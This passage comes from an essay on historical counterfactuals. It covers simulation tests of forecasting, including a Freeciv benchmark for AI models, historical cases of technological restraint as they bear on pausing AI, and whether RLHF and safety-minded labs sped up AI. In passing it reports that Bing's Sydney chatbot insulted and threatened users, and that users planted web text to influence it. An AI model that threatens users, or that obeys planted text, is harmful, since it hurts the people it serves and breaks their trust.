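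DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, used this idea to test the methods of social science in a programme called Ground Truth. Four teams built artificial societies, and other teams studied them without knowing the rules. The programme tested whether those teams could work out the causes, predict what would happen, and recommend changes that would improve the society (Naugle, Russell and colleagues, 2022). Sandia (2020), the American national laboratory that evaluated the teams' work, explains that social scientists normally cannot test whether their methods are valid, because they don't know the true causes and can't experiment freely. In Ground Truth, the research teams could collect their own data and run experiments.

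Graziul, Belikov and colleagues (2022), writing about their experience as one of the teams, conclude in *Does big data serve policy?* that large amounts of data are not enough to guide policy without context. The labels on the data often misled their analysts, who assumed that a word had its normal meaning when the simulated process behind it worked differently. The team made little progress with most single methods, but made more when separate groups tried competing approaches.

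Historians depend on labels too. "Appeasement" and "deterrence" carry assumptions about how the people involved will behave, and a historian who gives two events the same label may not notice that they had different causes. The researchers in Ground Truth could run experiments, which historians cannot do, and the society they studied was far simpler than Europe in 1914. They still had difficulties, which is a reason for caution about any claim to have worked out the causes of a real war from the one history we can observe.

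A second programme studied historical counterfactuals directly. IARPA's *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)* notes that hardly any earlier research had measured whether people's counterfactuals were accurate, even though intelligence agencies base many of their lessons on them. Participants studied what happened in a simulation, then judged how it would have gone if someone had acted differently. The organisers could check these judgements by running the simulation again with that change.

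One of the simulations was the strategy game Civilization V, in which players build rival civilisations over thousands of years. According to *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock*, IARPA chose it because, like real history, it is complex, involves chance and depends heavily on early events. Participants had to judge, for example, whether the Incas and the Swedes would go to war, and had to avoid relying on what they knew about the real world.

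IARPA says hundreds of people took part and that FOCUS helped analysts answer such questions correctly, but gives no figures. Few detailed results are public, but *A Crowd of 'Crowds Within'*, a 2021 conference poster by Widmer, Summerville and colleagues, reports on an IARPA-funded counterfactual forecasting competition.

Participants worked in teams of three on one of five simulations, which included the board game Stratego and the card game Hanabi. Each team spent 12 hours over six days answering 18 questions about three imagined changes. Members first studied what had actually happened and looked for similar cases. Then they listed at least five factors that could affect the outcome, made a forecast, discussed their disagreements and revised the forecast.

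Widmer and colleagues tried different ways of combining the three team members' answers. The best method included each person's first forecast as well as the revised one, and reduced the error score by 0.0066 compared with a simple average. That is a very small improvement. They do not report the teams' overall accuracy in the poster.

A result from Widmer and colleagues bears on Tetlock's idea about Iraq. When they gave more weight to people who had been more accurate about factual outcomes, the counterfactual answers became worse by 0.0019. The difference is so small that it may be due to chance, but it doesn't support the assumption that people who are right about what happened will also be right about what would have happened. A larger experiment of this kind would be useful, because the assumption is hard to test outside a simulation.

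Tetlock calls it a "leap of faith" to assume that people who get better at reasoning about simulated worlds will also do better in the real one. He thinks the ultimate test would be whether intelligence analysts who trained in simulations then made better forecasts about real policies. IARPA's public summary does not mention such a test.

### AI models and a strategy game

*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) tests AI models on Freeciv, a free game based on the Civilization series. Computer-controlled civilisations play against each other, and the researchers stop the game at turn 60. A model then reads a report of about 300 lines, with maps, on each civilisation's cities, technology, money and wars, and predicts the state of the game at intervals from turn 90 to turn 270.

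The benchmark's questions come from 11 games. There are 4,655 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a civilisation called the Komi will have more than 25 cities at turn 240. Another 2,310 have numerical answers, for which the model gives a range of values and how likely they are. Further questions are about facts already in the report, and the models got nearly all of these right, so they could read the reports well enough.

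Their forecasts were much less impressive. On the yes-or-no questions, the nine models that Lee and colleagues compare most closely had average Brier scores ranging from 0.220 (GPT-5.1) to 0.313 (Gemini 2.5 Flash). Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25. The average across the nine was 0.205 for turn 90 but rose to 0.264 by turn 270, which is worse than always answering 50%. All nine are older than the best models now available, which may well do better.

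The models were particularly bad at predicting ruin. Their forecasts of how much money a civilisation would have included a low figure, with a predicted 10% chance that the actual amount would be lower. In the later turns, the actual amount was lower about half the time.

Ten people also tried 24 of the number questions. Their combined forecast had an error of 0.154, slightly worse than the 0.152 they would have got by treating every range of values on the form as equally likely. Lee and colleagues treat this only as a check that people can do the task, because the group was small and the questions were demanding. The result is weak evidence of how people compare with AI models.

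The most relevant part of the benchmark is its paired worlds. The researchers copy the saved game at turn 60, change one thing, and let the altered game continue. In one version they switch a civilisation's government to a republic, and in another they give it 500 extra gold. Each model makes one forecast before learning of the change and another after.

Lee and colleagues then calculate an intervention gain, which measures how much closer the second forecast is than the first to what happened in the altered game. For a yes-or-no question with a Brier score, this comes to

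intervention gain = (p<sub>before</sub> − y)² − (p<sub>after</sub> − y)².

Here p<sub>before</sub> is the forecast without information about the change, p<sub>after</sub> is the forecast with it, and y is 1 if the event happened in the altered game and 0 if it didn't. Suppose a model gives a civilisation a 40% chance of becoming rich, raises this to 70% when told about the extra gold, and the civilisation becomes rich. The gain is 0.36 − 0.09 = 0.27.

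All nine models had positive average gains for both changes, ranging from 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and from 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold. So the models made some use of the information, but not much.

A positive gain doesn't prove that a model judged the effect of the change correctly. Suppose the civilisation would have become rich with or without the gold. A model that raises its forecast from 40% to 60% because of the gold still has a gain of 0.20, even though the gold made no difference, because its first forecast was too low. A stricter test would run both the original and the altered game many times, and compare the change in the model's forecast with the change in how often the event happens. Lee and colleagues suggest running each world many times in future work, since a single run depends partly on luck.

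They also gave Claude Opus 4.5 a placebo, a question with the same kind of wording but no real change to the game, to check whether the models were reacting simply to the "if". Its Brier score was 0.165, almost the same as the 0.169 it got without any condition. With the real switch to a republic, the score rose to 0.360, which is much worse. The model was evidently responding to the content of the change, though not necessarily well.

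The worse score has at least two possible explanations. The model may have misjudged what a republic would do, or the change may have made the game harder to predict. In the second case, the model's original forecast might have scored even worse in the altered world. The intervention gain would help distinguish between these explanations, but Opus 4.5 is not one of the nine models in that comparison.

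### From forecasts to counterfactuals

ForecastBench-Sim tests whether a model can predict what will happen after a change, which is one of Pearl's "doing" questions. The model never learns how the original game turned out. By contrast, a historian asked about Munich knows that war followed within a year and has to use that knowledge to judge how Hitler would have responded to a refusal.

To test the same skill in Freeciv, researchers would show a model the whole game up to turn 270 and ask what would have happened if the Komi had become a republic at turn 60. The real outcome contains useful clues. For instance, if a neighbour attacked the Komi at turn 100, it was probably more aggressive than anyone could have known at turn 60, and it might have attacked a republic too. But the model could also show hindsight bias and assume that the attack was bound to happen. Forecasts made at turn 60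 don't test whether a model can use such clues or whether it is misled by them.

Skill at forecasting does not guarantee skill at counterfactuals, as the machine with the hidden coin showed. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves this for AI systems that learn to predict the results of actions. It also offers a simple remedy, which needs no further training and works when hidden influences have the same effect whatever the action. For example, a boat heads north for an hour. The system predicts that it will end up 10 kilometres north of its starting point, but the boat ends up 2 kilometres east of that position, so a current must have pushed it. To judge where the boat would have been if it had headed east, the system predicts 10 kilometres east and adds the 2 kilometres of drift, which gives 12 kilometres east.

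The answer would be wrong if the current pushed harder on boats heading east than on boats heading north. That may be easy to check for a boat, but the effect of many political influences depends on what people do. British public opinion might have restrained a prime minister who wanted to fight for Czechoslovakia while having no effect on one who wanted to make concessions. A historian who measures how much opinion mattered under Chamberlain's policy therefore can't assume that it would have mattered as much under the opposite one.

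## Does the history of abandoned technologies show that AI could be held back?

Governments and companies have given up many powerful technologies, although people who think AI can't be held back often say that nobody does. The cases that matter most for AI are the ones where someone could have built the technology and stood to gain from it, but still held back.

Matthijs Maas, who researches AI governance, argues in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) that people have delayed or abandoned technologies more often than we remember, including some that seemed inevitable at the time. He thinks this should make us less pessimistic about restraining AI, though he doesn't claim it would be easy.

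Some of Maas's cases are delays. Nobody introduced the flying shuttle until 1733, after five thousand years of weaving, apparently because nobody had noticed the opportunity. In England, investors ignored mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Bureaucratic infighting slowed India's nuclear weapons programme. In AI itself, early funding and hardware favoured symbolic AI, which relies on explicit rules, and this may have held back neural networks by decades.

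Other projects ended altogether. The physicist Edward Teller planned a 10-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, but it was never built. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up "death dust", a radiological weapon. A Soviet committee cancelled OGAS, an early version of the internet. Governments abandoned most of the roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they undertook or considered. Maas's list later grew to about 160 candidates, though Maas said many needed much more investigation.

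### Why unbuilt technologies are easy to miss

Maas points out that unbuilt technologies tend to end up as "obscure footnotes", so a selection effect leads people to underestimate how often restraint has worked. Few people have heard of death dust, for example, compared with the atomic bomb. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose engineers proposed 100 dangerous technologies, and governments and companies built 60 and abandoned 40. If people today remember 90% of the built ones and 20% of the abandoned ones, they remember 54 and 8. Judging from those 62, they will conclude that about 13% of dangerous technologies are abandoned, when the true figure is 40%.

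Maas thinks people also misread the cases they do remember. When a state gives up a promising weapon because of its risks, later observers may assume that the weapon would never have worked and that the state would otherwise have raced to build it.

However, many of the forgotten projects may have been hopeless. An aircraft design that an engineer drops after a week because it could never fly leaves less of a trace than a working weapon that a president cancels. Finding more forgotten projects would therefore raise the number of abandoned technologies but might add few examples of restraint. A researcher who looks for abandoned technologies also has the opposite bias to the public, much like someone who lists only simultaneous inventions. Maas's list can show that restraint happens, but not how often, because it leaves out the technologies that people built.

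### Would anyone have built them?

Every case of restraint rests on the historical counterfactual that someone would have built the technology if nobody had held back. To defend it, a historian has to show that the technology would have worked, that whoever paid for it would have gained enough, and that nothing else would have stopped it. The flying shuttle is not a case of restraint, because nobody was holding back.

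Maas accepts that motives are hard to separate. In some of his cases, people stopped because they thought the technology unworkable, too expensive or redundant. In others, they stopped because of political instability or infighting. He finds only a few in which the decision seems to have reflected real concern about risks, treaty commitments, international standing or public pressure.

Nuclear power in Italy is one of the stronger cases. Italy had working nuclear power stations when the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986. Italians voted against nuclear power in a referendum the next year, and the country had shut its last reactors by 1990. *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* by AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, contrasts Italy with France, where building nuclear plants was much more acceptable. France is a reasonable stand-in for an Italy without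 the referendum because it is a neighbour with a similar economy and could use the same kinds of reactor. Italy would very probably have kept some nuclear power if the public had not turned against it, but it is much less certain that it would have built as much as France.

Nuclear power may have stalled because it is too expensive, but high costs can themselves result from restraint. According to AI Impacts, safety oversight has made nuclear plants ten times as expensive to build in the United States, and companies that build fewer plants have fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply. The counterfactual therefore depends on when the imagined history departs from ours. Regulation and public opposition began to slow construction in earnest around 1970, so nuclear power might have become much cheaper in a history that departs before then. In one that departs in 1987, it is already expensive.

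The electric car is a weaker case because petrol cars had practical advantages. Maas writes that electric cars held an equal share of the American market in the 1900s, but lost it because buyers saw petrol cars as more masculine and better suited to touring. But a kilogram of petrol holds several hundred times as much energy as a kilogram of the lead-acid batteries of the time, so even an inefficient engine could take a car much further. Drivers could also refuel in minutes. From 1912, electric starters spared them the hand crank, which had been a good reason to buy an electric car.

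Culture and engineering are hard to separate in the case of electric cars. People thought of them as feminine partly because they suited short trips and didn't need cranking. If more people had bought them, manufacturers might have invested more in batteries. But extra sales in 1910 would have had to bring something like the lithium-ion battery forward by many decades, which is hard to believe, so culture seems not to have decided the outcome. Even if it did, nobody gave up electric cars because they were dangerous, so the case is weak evidence about whether people would give up AI.

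### How often has restraint worked?

Nuclear weapons have the best data, but the rate of restraint depends on which countries we count. Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn’t) States Proliferate?*, finds that 31 countries at least explored the possibility of a weapons programme and ten acquired weapons, so 68% did not acquire them. But only 16 or 17 of the 31 launched programmes (summaries of the paper differ), and about 40% of those stopped before acquiring weapons.

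Countries that stop short of acquiring a weapon don't always do so out of restraint. Germany and Japan both worked on atomic bombs during the Second World War until defeat ended their efforts. South Africa is about as clear a case of restraint as there is, because it dismantled its nuclear weapons after becoming one of the ten countries to acquire them.

AI Impacts uses a much stricter test than Maas. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* counts a case only if someone could have expected to gain substantially from a technology and gave it up because of harms that would not have fallen directly on them. Its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists only three investigated cases: nuclear power, geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet) and vaccine trials that infect volunteers on purpose. A further list of plausible cases includes genetically modified crops and airships.

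The two projects also classify some technologies differently. Maas includes Excalibur, an American plan for space-based missile defence, among the projects that ended because of concerns about risk and treaty commitments. AI Impacts puts it on a separate list of technologies that people may have failed to pursue for other reasons, and hasn't investigated it.

The table shows, with invented numbers, how much these choices can matter. A "doubtful" case is an abandoned technology that might have failed anyway because of its cost or performance.

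| Technologies included | Built | Clear restraint | Doubtful | Rate if doubtful cases count as restraint | Rate if we leave them out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 50 well-known ones | 30 | 6 | 14 | 40% | 17% |
| Only the 24 most valuable | 18 | 2 | 4 | 25% | 10% |
| All 50, plus 20 forgotten ones | 30 | 10 | 30 | 57% | 25% |

Two honest researchers could report 10% and 57% from the same archives. The right-hand column is more relevant to AI, because not building something that doesn't work takes no restraint. But leaving out every doubtful case is too strict, since some of those technologies would have worked. The row for the most valuable technologies is also more relevant, because AI is already very valuable.

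The answer also depends on whether we count countries or technologies. Most countries that considered nuclear weapons never got them, but the technology itself wasn't held back, because the United States built the bomb and nine countries now have it. Similarly, Italy gave up nuclear power, but other countries still use it.

For many technologies, partial restraint is useful. A country that builds half as many nuclear plants produces about half as much waste. AI Impacts warns that AI may be different, because a single powerful system could endanger the whole world. In that case, everyone capable of building one has to refrain. If there are ten such developers and each has an independent 90% chance of refraining, the chance that all ten refrain is about 35%. A treaty could improve these odds by making each developer's restraint depend on the others', but in a race the same dependence could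 make them worse.

### The plan to give up the atomic bomb

In 1946 the United States had the only atomic bombs and offered to give them up. The financier Bernard Baruch presented the proposal at the United Nations that June. Under the Baruch Plan, an international authority would have controlled all nuclear activities that could threaten world security. The Soviet Union would have had to open its resources to a survey at the start, while the United States would have kept its bombs until a late stage. No country could have used its Security Council veto to escape punishment for breaking the rules.

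The Soviet Union proposed instead that countries ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months. In December 1946 ten members of the UN's Atomic Energy Commission voted for the Baruch Plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which in effect ended the plan. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, conclude that the failure of the Baruch Plan for international control of nuclear weapons was overdetermined, and that clearer and better-informed policymaking would probably not have saved it. Stalin was committed to building a bomb and opposed to foreign inspectors. Many American officials wanted to keep their country's bombs and expected its monopoly to last for years. Even with goodwill, the two sides might not have agreed on inspections, because any thorough enough to reassure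 the United States would also have shown it where to strike, and the Soviet Union would have seen them as a threat to its survival.

Zaidi and Dafoe list some "distant counterfactuals", changes that might have made agreement possible. The two countries might have had fewer conflicting interests in Europe and Asia, or been equally powerful, or had leaders who worried much more about an arms race. Stalin might also have died in the autumn of 1945 and left more accommodating successors, a possibility they take from the historian Vladislav Zubok.

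Stalin was 66, so his death would have required only a small change to history. But for the plan to succeed, his successors would also have had to accept inspectors, and the Americans would have had to offer terms under which they disarmed sooner. It is therefore fair to call the failure overdetermined, but this is a judgement about one episode, and historians know less about its Soviet side. Zaidi and Dafoe caution that a single large shock could have changed the outcome, so they pay more attention to how the people involved reacted at each stage than to the fact that the plan failed.

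For AI, they infer that governments may seriously consider radical proposals when a technology is spectacular enough and the world is in crisis, but that support can disappear quickly. In 1946 even some hawks backed international control, as long as it required little sacrifice from the United States. They also infer that a workable agreement is hard to reach even when negotiators are willing to compromise.

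The later and more modest Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 did better than the Baruch Plan. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of them, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it would have locked in American dominance. The 1968 treaty became possible once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop more countries getting the bomb. On this view, the United States and China are unlikely to agree on AI until both see a benefit in holding back.

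However, some of the countries that never built a bomb would probably have refrained without the treaty. Bunk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* compares the treaty in its early years to a white picket fence. It had no effective verification at the time, and France, China and several countries with active weapons programmes stayed out.

### How AI compares

A past case is useful only if it resembles AI in whatever made restraint succeed or fail. Four differences seem especially important.

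AI can earn money while it is still being developed, whereas Teller's giant bomb would have earned nothing before it was finished. Maas notes that restraint has been easier when a project had a long and uncertain path to any payoff. AI companies sell each model while developing the next, and Microsoft had already put $10 billion into OpenAI by early 2023. The cases that AI Impacts studied are less similar to AI than the value at stake suggests. Getting COVID-19 vaccines a month sooner might have been worth billions or even trillions of dollars to the world, but it isn't clear that Pfizer or Moderna could have collected much of it. AI Impacts regards this as the main reason to doubt that its cases show people resisting a strong temptation.

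In 1945 one government controlled the atomic bomb. Private companies in several countries are developing AI, but few of them are near the frontier. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped, the next developer might need a couple of years. Having so few leading developers makes AI easier to hold back than a technology that dozens of countries could build, but this advantage may not last. A finished model is a file that anyone who obtains it can copy, unlike a nuclear reactor.

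Zaidi and Dafoe thought nuclear activity was easier to verify than AI, because other countries can detect bomb tests and control the supply of nuclear materials with little disruption to industry. AI Impacts adds that a data centre training an AI may look much like one updating a search engine. But training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips that only a handful of factories make.

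*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) explains why this advantage could disappear. Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability, and estimates range from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60 each year. Scher and colleagues would require monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10,000 such chips to train today. Sixteen chips would be enough in about six years at the slowest estimated rate, and in about a year and a half at the fastest. Scher and colleagues therefore also want to restrict research on algorithms, which would be harder to police than chips.

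Baruch's proposal for international control of atomic energy and Italy's vote against nuclear power both followed visible harm, the first at Hiroshima and the second at Chernobyl. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that a future technology may not cause such visible harm before governments have to make decisions about it. Even after Hiroshima, fear of the bomb wasn't enough to get Baruch's proposal adopted in 1946, so a disaster may make restraint more popular without making it possible. Public support can also develop without a disaster. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people, including many researchers, signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support for it and broad scientific agreement that it will be safe.

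Its profitability makes AI look harder to hold back than most of the technologies on Maas's list. The concentrated supply of chips is the feature that most favours restraint, but few of the historical cases apart from nuclear materials have anything comparable. Evidence about today's chip supply is therefore more useful than a longer list of abandoned weapons.

### Precedents for and against a pause

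Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted a treaty, led by the United States and China, to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at all cognitive tasks. It would prohibit training runs that use more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations, about a quarter of the number used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. They cite a precedent for each of the treaty's articles. One is the protocol on blinding laser weapons, which shows that governments can agree to ban a weapon as well as limit its spread.

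Scher and colleagues write that a precedent shows governments could adopt a similar rule, but not that the rule would work for AI. The Non-Proliferation Treaty probably kept the number of nuclear powers down, but India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea still acquired nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues think even one such failure could be catastrophic with superintelligence, so they propose stricter terms than any of their precedents had.

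Opponents of a pause can point to other precedents. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then ran a huge secret weapons programme. A government that kept to a similar AI treaty might find that its rival had not. *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) warns that AI companies can change global security faster than governments can design rules.

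Both sides of this debate cite the Baruch Plan. *Cold War to Code War*, by the campaign group ControlAI, which wants limits on AI, takes the plan's failure as a reason to design treaties that make it easier for countries to give up some sovereignty. It also cites the later SALT agreements as evidence that bitter rivals can cooperate. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) suggests that an international monopoly on a dangerous technology may be much less feasible than targeted, partial measures. The second reading fits the nuclear record better, but partial measures might not be enough if a single AI system could cause a catastrophe.

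Successful restraint can also be a mistake, even in the cases that give the best evidence that people can hold a technology back. AI Impacts estimates that blocking nuclear power has sometimes cost countries tens of billions of dollars and caused thousands of deaths a year, and the delay to COVID-19 vaccines may have caused many thousands more. Halting AI could likewise delay medicines and other benefits, and the case for it depends on how dangerous AI is, which we can't learn from a list of abandoned technologies.

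That makes it important to know how a pause would end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined earlier treaties on arms and the environment and found none that named specific conditions for ending the whole treaty. The treaties mostly covered withdrawal by a single country. Finke recommends that an AI agreement run for a fixed period while a new organisation works out when development could safely resume. Countries could leave earlier in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about that long to build, so the other members would have some time to respond.

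The length of the pause also affects which precedents are relevant. Scher and colleagues want to be able to stop for decades, though they think even five years might reduce the risk substantially. Technologies that people delayed for five years are much easier to find than ones that every country gave up for good.

Barnett argues that governments should at least keep open the option of a pause. He classes progress in algorithms and the release of dangerous models as almost impossible to reverse, whereas a refusal to allow international inspections could be reversed later. He thinks that acting now to preserve the option would be a relatively small burden. A government could accept this argument if it thought that there was a reasonable chance of wanting a pause later and that starting to track chips now would make a pause more likely to succeed. It would not have to believe that restraint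 usually works.

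## Did AI safety research and safety-minded companies speed up AI?

People who wanted AI to be safe may have sped up its development. They developed a training method that made chatbots pleasant enough to sell, and they helped to found or fund DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, three of the leading AI companies. Some critics think AI would be years behind without them. Defenders think others would have built much the same systems a little later, with less concern for the risks.

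The training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A model that has only learned to predict text may respond to a question with more questions. In RLHF, people pick which of the model's answers they prefer, a second model learns to predict their choices, and developers adjust the first model until the second gives its answers high scores. Paul Christiano and colleagues published the method in 2017, after using it to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. Christiano hoped it would be a step towards harder problems in AI safety. Five years later, OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT.

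Christiano has made what he calls a wild guess that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, on RLHF and early language models, brought powerful AI forward by a few days. Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum where people debate AI risk, thought RLHF had done much more to speed up AI. In early 2023 he estimated that ChatGPT accounted for about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, partly because it had started a race between Google and Microsoft, and he credited most of its success to RLHF.

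Christiano and Habryka were partly talking about different histories. Christiano's estimate of a few days was for removing one person's work, which colleagues might have done instead. Removing RLHF altogether would be a larger change. Christiano thought that if OpenAI had had RLHF but never released ChatGPT, powerful AI would have been delayed by one to four weeks. Habryka estimated ChatGPT's effect at 8 to 16 weeks. Their estimates for roughly the same history were therefore much closer than "a few days" and "$10 billion" suggest.

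### Could OpenAI have managed without RLHF?

Christiano thought that supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate good conversations, would have had a very similar effect. He believed that ChatGPT caused a sensation because the public had not realised how good language models had become, and that people would have found out soon anyway, at the latest when OpenAI released GPT-4.

Habryka thought supervised training would have been much more laborious and worse at stopping a chatbot from saying offensive things. A chatbot is worth much more if it doesn't embarrass its owner, though giving slightly better answers on average may not add much value.

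Two OpenAI models allowed a rough comparison. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate the answers that people had rated highest, and text-davinci-003 with RLHF. Christiano saw real but modest differences between them. However, the two may also have learned from different data, and tests on ordinary tasks don't show how a chatbot copes with thousands of people trying to provoke it. Some researchers also count training on highly rated answers as a kind of RLHF, so anyone imagining a world without RLHF has to decide whether text-davinci-002 exists in it.

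In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. The chatbot, known by its code name, Sydney, insulted and threatened some users. Habryka treated this as a natural experiment because Microsoft seemed to have used supervised training instead of RLHF. He thought the result was commercially unviable.

This was a much weaker natural experiment than Card's comparison of Miami with other cities. The claim that Microsoft had not used RLHF was an outsider's guess. Unlike ChatGPT, Sydney also ran on an early version of GPT-4 and could search the web, where users planted text to influence it. Christiano thought that Microsoft had simply trained Sydney badly. It repeated itself in a way that text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA did not, though neither of them was trained with RLHF.

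Better evidence came in 2024 from *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, Patel's interview with the researcher who led the creation of ChatGPT. Schulman said that one round of training on human-written answers would not have been enough. Several rounds, with people editing the model's own answers, could have got "pretty close", but this "would have been non-trivial". So Christiano was right that OpenAI could have managed without RLHF, but Habryka was right that the substitute would have taken real effort.

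The interview also weakens the evidence from Sydney. Schulman recalled that OpenAI's first fine-tuned versions of GPT-4 sometimes gave "pretty unhinged outputs". OpenAI had trained those versions with its full set of instruction-following methods, including reinforcement learning. An early GPT-4 could evidently misbehave even with this training, so Sydney's behaviour is weak evidence of what happens without it.

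### Would others have used it soon?

Christiano doubted that everyone else would have ignored RLHF. Schulman's team specialised in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3 succeeded, so he expected it would have tried RLHF or something equally good. Habryka replied that Schulman was also concerned about safety, and might have avoided the work if someone had persuaded him that it would speed up AI. As far as Habryka knew, Anthropic was the only other company with its own RLHF system, and its founders came from OpenAI. Neither Schulman's team nor Anthropic shows that people outside this circle would have developed RLHF.

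By 2022, though, a product like ChatGPT was close. Anthropic had trained its chatbot Claude by that summer. According to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, decided not to release Claude because he feared triggering a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT about three months later, and the race began anyway. Google already had chatbots, and OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August. If OpenAI had never released ChatGPT, GPT-4 might have started the race when it came out in March 2023. That suggests a delay of under four months, unless ChatGPT's success was why OpenAI released GPT-4 when it did.

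None of this shows how much later a good chatbot would have arrived if nobody had worked on RLHF in 2017. By 2022, most of what a good chatbot needs already existed, partly because of the people whose influence is in dispute.

According to Habryka, researchers who worked on RLHF before ChatGPT thought it quite plausible that nobody else would do the same work, and they did not defend it by saying that others would. He remembered Christiano arguing that a lack of RLHF was probably not holding back commercial AI, because otherwise more of the people trying to make AI more capable would already have been working on RLHF. But people can overlook a useful idea for a long time, as weavers did with the flying shuttle.

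Christiano has also argued that as RLHF became more important, it became more and more certain that others would develop it. The time they would have taken limits the credit for the method's safety benefits and the blame for its commercial use equally. He accepts that doing things sooner matters, but thinks the harm in this case was small.

### Turning dollars into days

Habryka estimated total investment in AI at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, including spending inside large companies. He guessed that it could vary by about 50% from year to year and that new products caused half of this variation, which gives products an effect of $50 billion to $125 billion. His $10 billion figure for ChatGPT is 8% to 20% of that, which he thought reasonable for the most successful AI product of recent years.

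Christiano first objected that if people credited every important event this generously, the effects would add up to far more than the real variation in investment. He later pointed out a flaw in this objection. Independent influences partly cancel out, so it is their variances that add up, not their sizes. If 100 of them each raise or lower investment by $10 billion, the typical variation in the total is

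√(100 × 10²) = $100 billion,

and not $1,000 billion. There is room for many influences as large as the one Habryka claimed for ChatGPT.

Once Christiano realised how broadly Habryka was defining investment, he was willing to accept that ChatGPT had raised it by 2% to 5%. He guessed that such an increase would bring powerful AI forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year.

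A simple model shows why the conversion is so uncertain. Suppose the world now spends $400 billion a year on AI, and powerful AI will arrive after another $4 trillion of spending. ChatGPT might add $10 billion to spending once, or raise it by 2.5% every year.

| | Spending would stay at $400 billion a year | Spending would double every year |
|---|---|---|
| **An extra $10 billion, once** | 9 days sooner | 1 day sooner |
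| **An extra 2.5%, every year** | 89 days sooner | 11 days sooner |

An extra $10 billion saves less time when spending is growing fast, because by the end the world is spending that much in about a day. Habryka also thought the money ChatGPT attracted would go more directly into building powerful AI, making it three to five times as effective as the average dollar. Two people could therefore agree that ChatGPT attracted $10 billion and still disagree about whether it saved a day or most of a year.

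Some of the money would also have been spent later without ChatGPT. If Google would have spent it six months later, ChatGPT brought that spending forward by six months but did not add to it. Christiano preferred to ask how much spending was brought forward, and by how long.

Other effects may matter more than timing. Habryka worried more about extra companies in the race, particularly ones as large as Google and Microsoft, which he thought would be less careful and would make regulation harder. But TIME reports that ChatGPT also alerted regulators to the dangers of AI, which may have helped.

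### Three companies founded out of worry

Christiano thought safety-minded people were more open to criticism for helping to train language models than for inventing RLHF. Much of that training happened at companies they had helped to start. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, who became their first major investor. Fear of what the leading company might do then helped create two competitors. In 2015 Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others founded OpenAI, partly because they did not trust Google, which had bought DeepMind. In 2021 a group that had come to distrust OpenAI left to found Anthropic.

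The journalist Karen Hao gives the most detailed evidence that this hastened the race. She reports that Amodei, who then oversaw safety teams at OpenAI, pushed to train GPT-3 on 10,000 of the most powerful chips at once, when a few dozen counted as large-scale. Some colleagues wanted to proceed more gradually. Amodei argued that OpenAI should get ahead as fast as possible but delay releasing the model to allow time to make it safe. OpenAI began offering access to GPT-3 within months.

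Hao argues that no company other than OpenAI would have spent so much on language models then. After GPT-3 appeared, the head of Google's research division proposed pooling the company's computing power to train one giant model, but Google's leaders did not agree until ChatGPT alarmed them. A Chinese researcher told Hao that no team in China could have raised $1 billion for such a vague goal. One critic of Anthropic guesses that without OpenAI, a product like ChatGPT would have taken at least a few years longer.

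The evidence about Google is useful because it shows what a rival did when that rival had the people, the money and a successful example to copy. But it shows only that Google hesitated for about two and a half years. Google might have changed its mind by the end of the third year, and the experiment kept getting cheaper. If the cost of computing halves every two years, a training run that cost $10 million in 2020 would cost about $300,000 in 2030. By then, many universities and start-ups could afford to test what happens when a language model gets bigger.

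Delaying the start of AI research may also delay human-level AI by a shorter time. In a 2023 discussion, one participant argued that even if safety-minded people had given AI research a ten-year head start, a world without them would have reached human-level AI less than four years after ours, because its researchers would have begun with much better chips. Another guessed that the speed-up was around five years. Both are guesses by well-informed people, and nobody has found a way to test them.

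### Manheim's quiet timeline

In October 2025 David Manheim, who studies AI risk, wrote a scenario in which nobody takes human-level AI seriously outside science fiction. In it, DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic do not exist. Google, Microsoft and some Chinese companies still develop language models, but see them as a way to automate office work. By 2021 their models are a little better than GPT-2, and cloud providers sell them as "text-parrots". Nobody spends much on making them larger.

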